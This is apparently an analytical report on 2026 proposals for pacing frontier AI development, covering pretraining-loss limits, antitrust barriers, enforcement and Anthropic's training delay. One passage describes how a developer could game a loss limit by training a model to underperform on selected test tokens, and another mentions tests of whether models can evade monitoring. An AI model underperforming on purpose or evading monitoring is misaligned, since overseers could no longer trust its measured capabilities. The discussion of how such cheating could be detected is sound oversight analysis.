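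Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.07 would have taken more than three years at the old rate, but takes a little over five months at the new one. The figures come from only 13 models, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

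Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits, based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only after reaching an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He admitted the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Altman connected the proposal to the standards companies had promised to develop under the White House accord.

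Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), saying he was "responding in kind". A month earlier, Anthropic had made METR redact most of its best evidence about the company's pace to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders do not know whether the loss curve was part of that evidence, but companies rarely publish such data, and it is hard to believe that Anthropic would have done so that week if OpenAI had not gone first.

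### Why the two companies disagree

Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on pretraining would miss much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the OpenAI figures that Kaplan used, alongside the scores that each model received on Anthropic's version of a general index of capability:

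| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would combine three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the figures.

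A company can also cheat on a loss limit by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, but it may still be extremely capable. More subtly, a company could train a model with a loss of 0.76 to give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the test. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the total, raising the average to about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's. Auditors might catch this by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to see whether its loss falls again, but Pachocki did not name anyone to do so.

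A limit on loss would also become more tempting to break, because companies could keep inventing better training methods without using them in a large model, and a company that later broke the limit could use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit with a reasonable third party as referee, mainly because even a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods.

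Measuring computing power instead would not avoid these problems. On the day Kaplan replied, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. A limit set at 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, would not have affected those models.

Anthropic and OpenAI cannot yet compare their losses directly, because each measures loss on its own code. Predictable code gives a lower loss, so a model that scores 0.80 at Anthropic may be better or worse than one that scores 0.80 at OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. But with separate scales, neither company can tell from the curves which of them is ahead, and in the models of close races, knowing this tempts companies to cut safety. A shared test would make a common limit easier to enforce,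 but it would also show the companies how close the race was.

Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the two companies share data on their progress but disagree about how to measure it and when to slow down. They have come closer to discussing an actual limit than any other pair of developers, but have not agreed on what the limit would be, who would judge whether it had been crossed, or what the penalty would be.

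### Has cooperation waited for verification?

Companies have mostly cooperated without verification. The Forum's members exchange warnings with no outside check, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves without appointing anyone to confirm them. The accord's signatories promised to have auditors before anyone had decided how much the auditors should see. The 2025 tests were a form of verification, but they covered only products that anyone could buy.

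OpenAI and Anthropic have also each slowed down without proof that the other would. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had paused training and testing of their most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. The companies made these decisions separately, and either could reverse its own without breaking a promise to the other.

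AI developers have shared findings and accepted loosely worded standards, which expose them to little risk, but they have not agreed to a shared limit on pace, where a company that cheated could gain the most. This is evidence that rivals will cooperate somewhat before they can verify each other's conduct, and it fits the claim that they need more verification when they have more to lose. The same pattern could also mean that companies agree to whatever demands little of them and would avoid a real limit even with perfect verification. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right until someone offers the companies a limit that outsiders can check.

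Judging by the timing, verification has done little so far to bring about cooperation. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, but the White House accord followed a summer of alarming incidents, and the President brought the companies together. No company has publicly made a sacrifice because an evaluator reported that a rival was being careful.

The exchange of loss curves is better evidence for disclosure. OpenAI gave up some secrecy, and Anthropic did the same less than two weeks later, although their chief executives are on bad terms. But a careless developer could have published the same curve without giving up any more secrecy, so each company learned more about how capable its rival was than about how careful it was.

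Anthropic and OpenAI are also the only companies that appear in every row of the table at the start of this section. Google appears in three rows, Meta and Microsoft in two each, and no Chinese developer is a named participant in any. Cooperation is most established between Anthropic and OpenAI, but a limit that bound only those two would leave both exposed to competition from all other developers.

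## What else stands in the way once claims can be checked?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic could each check anything the other said about its safety work, cheaply and without leaking secrets, they would still have no common limit to check against, little power to punish a breach, and no way to bind developers that had not signed an agreement. Meeting to settle these matters might also be illegal.

### Which agreements does competition law forbid?

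American antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

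A joint pause in AI development could fall into the first group. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thought a pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but warned that a court could easily see it as restricting output.

Sharing incident reports or test methods is safer, because each company remains free to build and sell what it likes. A federal law on joint research puts qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, but the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Good intentions are no defence to price fixing. If two developers agreed not to undercut each other so that both could afford safety research, a court could still condemn the deal *per se*.

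In an earlier paper, Felstead compared four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, developers stop work on a type of model after one such model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
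| **Contract** | Developers promise one another to pause if any member's model fails | Considerable |
| **Shared auditor** | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them all when one fails | Still looks like a joint restriction, but the companies have an arguable defence |
| **Legal duty** | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

The defence of a shared auditor relies on a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football. Teams must agree on some rules to have games to sell, so the court weighed the benefits of their agreement instead of condemning it outright. It still struck down the restriction at issue. AI companies would have to argue that they cannot offer safe frontier models without a common rule, which is difficult when they already sell such models without one.

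Verification can increase the legal risk of a pause. The written threshold and shared auditor that help rivals trust the pause also help a plaintiff prove that they agreed to it.

OpenAI's charter shows how small the difference can be between a company's own decision and an agreement with a competitor. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Felstead points out that a promise only to stop competing would be OpenAI's own decision. Assistance presumably requires the other project's consent, so carrying out the whole promise might count as an illegal agreement.

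### The September lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made their deal largely on 12 September, when Amodei's essay appeared and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent paying customers across the country. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

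The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and courts do not infer one merely because competitors watch each other and behave alike. Four executives' public praise for an idea is fairly weak evidence, especially since they named no limit or date. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since published comparable data on their progress, and each has slowed some of its own training. The plaintiffs could cite this even if each company decided alone. No ruling had been reported by early December.

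Even a weak legal case can discourage cooperation. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $20, their losses would total $200 million, and tripled damages would come to $600 million. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid discussing cooperation at all.

### Does safety work need a waiver?

Amodei had expected legal trouble. His September essay asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

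Each man is right about a different kind of cooperation. Developers can already admit evaluators and report incidents without an exemption, and they can probably test each other's models too. Felstead suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators. A binding limit on training carries much more legal risk, so a waiver would matter most there.

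In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could issue guidance quickly. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against the withdrawal. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

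However, guidance mainly covers what the regulators will do, and it would not stop customers from suing, as the September plaintiffs did. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the law on joint research to allow restrictions that reduce a demonstrated risk, provided they are transparent, temporary and open to review. Those conditions would help answer the obvious objection that an exemption could shelter an ordinary cartel.

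### A limit that nobody has written

Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" on training included no referee or agreed figure, and the companies do not yet have a common unit for setting such limits. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per token.

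Suppose one model splits a text into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 1,040. Another model predicts the same text equally well, with the same total loss, but splits it into 1,600 tokens. Its average is 0.65, so it looks far more advanced and is already below the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

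A common unit would not settle what to limit. The main candidates need different evidence:

| What to limit | What a checker must establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The model's true score on a shared test | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability, unless safeguards keep up | Whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are good enough | Depends on disputed judgments |
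| Use of new models in AI research | When a model was ready, and which models researchers are using | Older models can continue the work |
| Computing power for AI research | How the company divides its chips | The company can quickly switch chips back |

Amodei favours the second and third. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers the fourth to the second. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that disputes over which models to block are unavoidable because no one can yet assess the risks well. A company and its auditor could disagree for months about whether a safeguard was adequate, but they could read the number of chips from a meter.

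In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would pay at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it, as to speed. Those measures would cover more of the danger, but they would also give the companies more numbers to disagree about.

It can be unclear what even a simple rule covers. Larsen and colleagues ask what would count as cheating on a loss limit if a company trained its model to predict several tokens at once or changed how it divides text into tokens. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Ten upgrades of 5% each would make a model 63% better, but a company could say none was significant.

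Any limit would also suit some companies better than others. At the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for OpenAI since February, a company whose best model had a loss of 0.72 would reach a limit of 0.70 in about seven weeks, and one at 0.78 would reach it in about six months. Even if both companies preferred some limit to none and trusted each other completely, they might not agree on the number.

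### What can a company do about a cheat?

If there were a limit and an evaluator found that a developer had broken it, the developer's rivals might not find out right away. The White House accord has auditors report to the company's own board, and evaluators also recommend reporting to the company's managers first.

Rivals who found out that a company was cheating could speed up too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a careful company gets 0 when its rival goes fast, and 1 if it retaliates by going fast as well. Both companies got 3 while they were careful. The threat of retaliation may deter cheating, but carrying it out restarts the race that the agreement was meant to stop, and the public bears much of the added risk.

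Even when developers can tell that a rival has broken an agreement, they may have no good way to punish it. They could sue for breach of contract, but courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that illegally restrains trade. They could stop sharing safety warnings with the rival, but that would make its models more dangerous. If they persuaded cloud providers to cut it off, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott. They could also publish what they knew, but this would put pressure on the rival only if customers cared.

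Enforcement then falls to the government. A fine deters cheating only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If a company expected to make $500 million by breaking a limit and had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than $1 billion. New York's maximum fine for a first violation of its new law is $1 million, a thousand times less. The power to block a model is a stronger deterrent because it takes away the gain. Amodei now wants the government to have that power over commercial releases and models used only inside a company.

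### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between the leading American companies would not bind Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download). These models are some months behind the American leaders. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index in early December.

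The size of the gap determines how long the leaders can go slowly without being overtaken. If outsiders are *L* months behind and keep their present speed while the leaders slow to a fraction *r* of theirs, the outsiders catch up after

*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

If the leaders were six months ahead, they could work at half speed for a year, or stop completely for six months, before the followers caught up. They might have longer, because followers copy the leaders' methods and train on answers from the leaders' models, and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down.

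Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether such a lead is enough. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he supports three bills on chip exports and security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's position as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. Because the American lead is nowhere near that long, he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary.

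Open-weight models are another problem for any agreement. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can train away the safeguards on their own computers. An evaluator working inside the developer can check what happened before release but not what people do with the model afterwards. Limits on such models would therefore have to take effect before publication and need the cooperation of the developer or its government.

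### What one company can do alone

A company that delays training on its own does not need a waiver or a partner. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

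Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. If 100 people moved for only six weeks, they would add more than 11 person-years of safety work.

The delay probably does much less to slow capabilities. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks when pretraining is stopped, so staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when the training run starts.

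Anthropic made a second change that could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the project estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes the wait covers every small improvement, and all these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

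Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. A company that takes care when its competitors do not may therefore lose less money than its executives fear. But investors may equally have decided that the delay was too short to matter, and one morning's trading is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

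### Who should set the terms?

Amodei no longer relies mainly on voluntary promises. His second essay proposes a federal law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
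3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also thinks, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, that a company that complies with the law should still be open to lawsuits for harm it carelessly causes.

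The most common objection is that such rules would benefit Anthropic. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The objection has some force for the third element, because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and its rivals would have to catch up. It is weaker for the fourth, because a rule about much more capable models would restrict the leading company first.

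Karpf wants governments to impose the rules without letting the industry shape them. He doubts that evaluators without state power behind them could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who did similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would have to come from people with a stake in the company. He compares this arrangement to the one between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed in a fraud. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said the agency could do much more to enforce existing rules against AI companies.

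Amodei had already called in June for the government to be able to block dangerous models, and in November, two months after Karpf's article, he proposed that the law also require embedded evaluators. The two men now agree on more than the article implies. They still disagree about how far a company should help write the rules it must follow. Officials need the company's technical knowledge because only its staff can see much of what they would regulate. But the company also knows better than officials do which rules would hurt its rivals most.

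Many people do not trust Anthropic in that role. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some of the signatories want AI development to go faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular remedy.

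Amodei's second essay, published twelve days later, gives Anthropic's side. He admits that the company has made many mistakes but says that it has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. He denies that its strategy of leading by example means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argued that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has a weaker excuse for speeding up the race by staying in first.

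Others want development to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that it would cover systems already in use. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a mutual slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

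Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, values its benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard it is to build safely and whether China would agree to a deal. Better verification between American companies would not settle either question.

A legal halt would remove the antitrust problem, and it might be easier to check than a speed limit because inspectors would not have to judge how fast is too fast. But a country or company that cheated while everyone else stopped would gain even more than under a speed limit. Legislators would also have to define what must stop. Casar has said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. Amodei describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum, and Anthropic has for years used AI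 for tasks at the harmless end, such as writing the code that filters training data.
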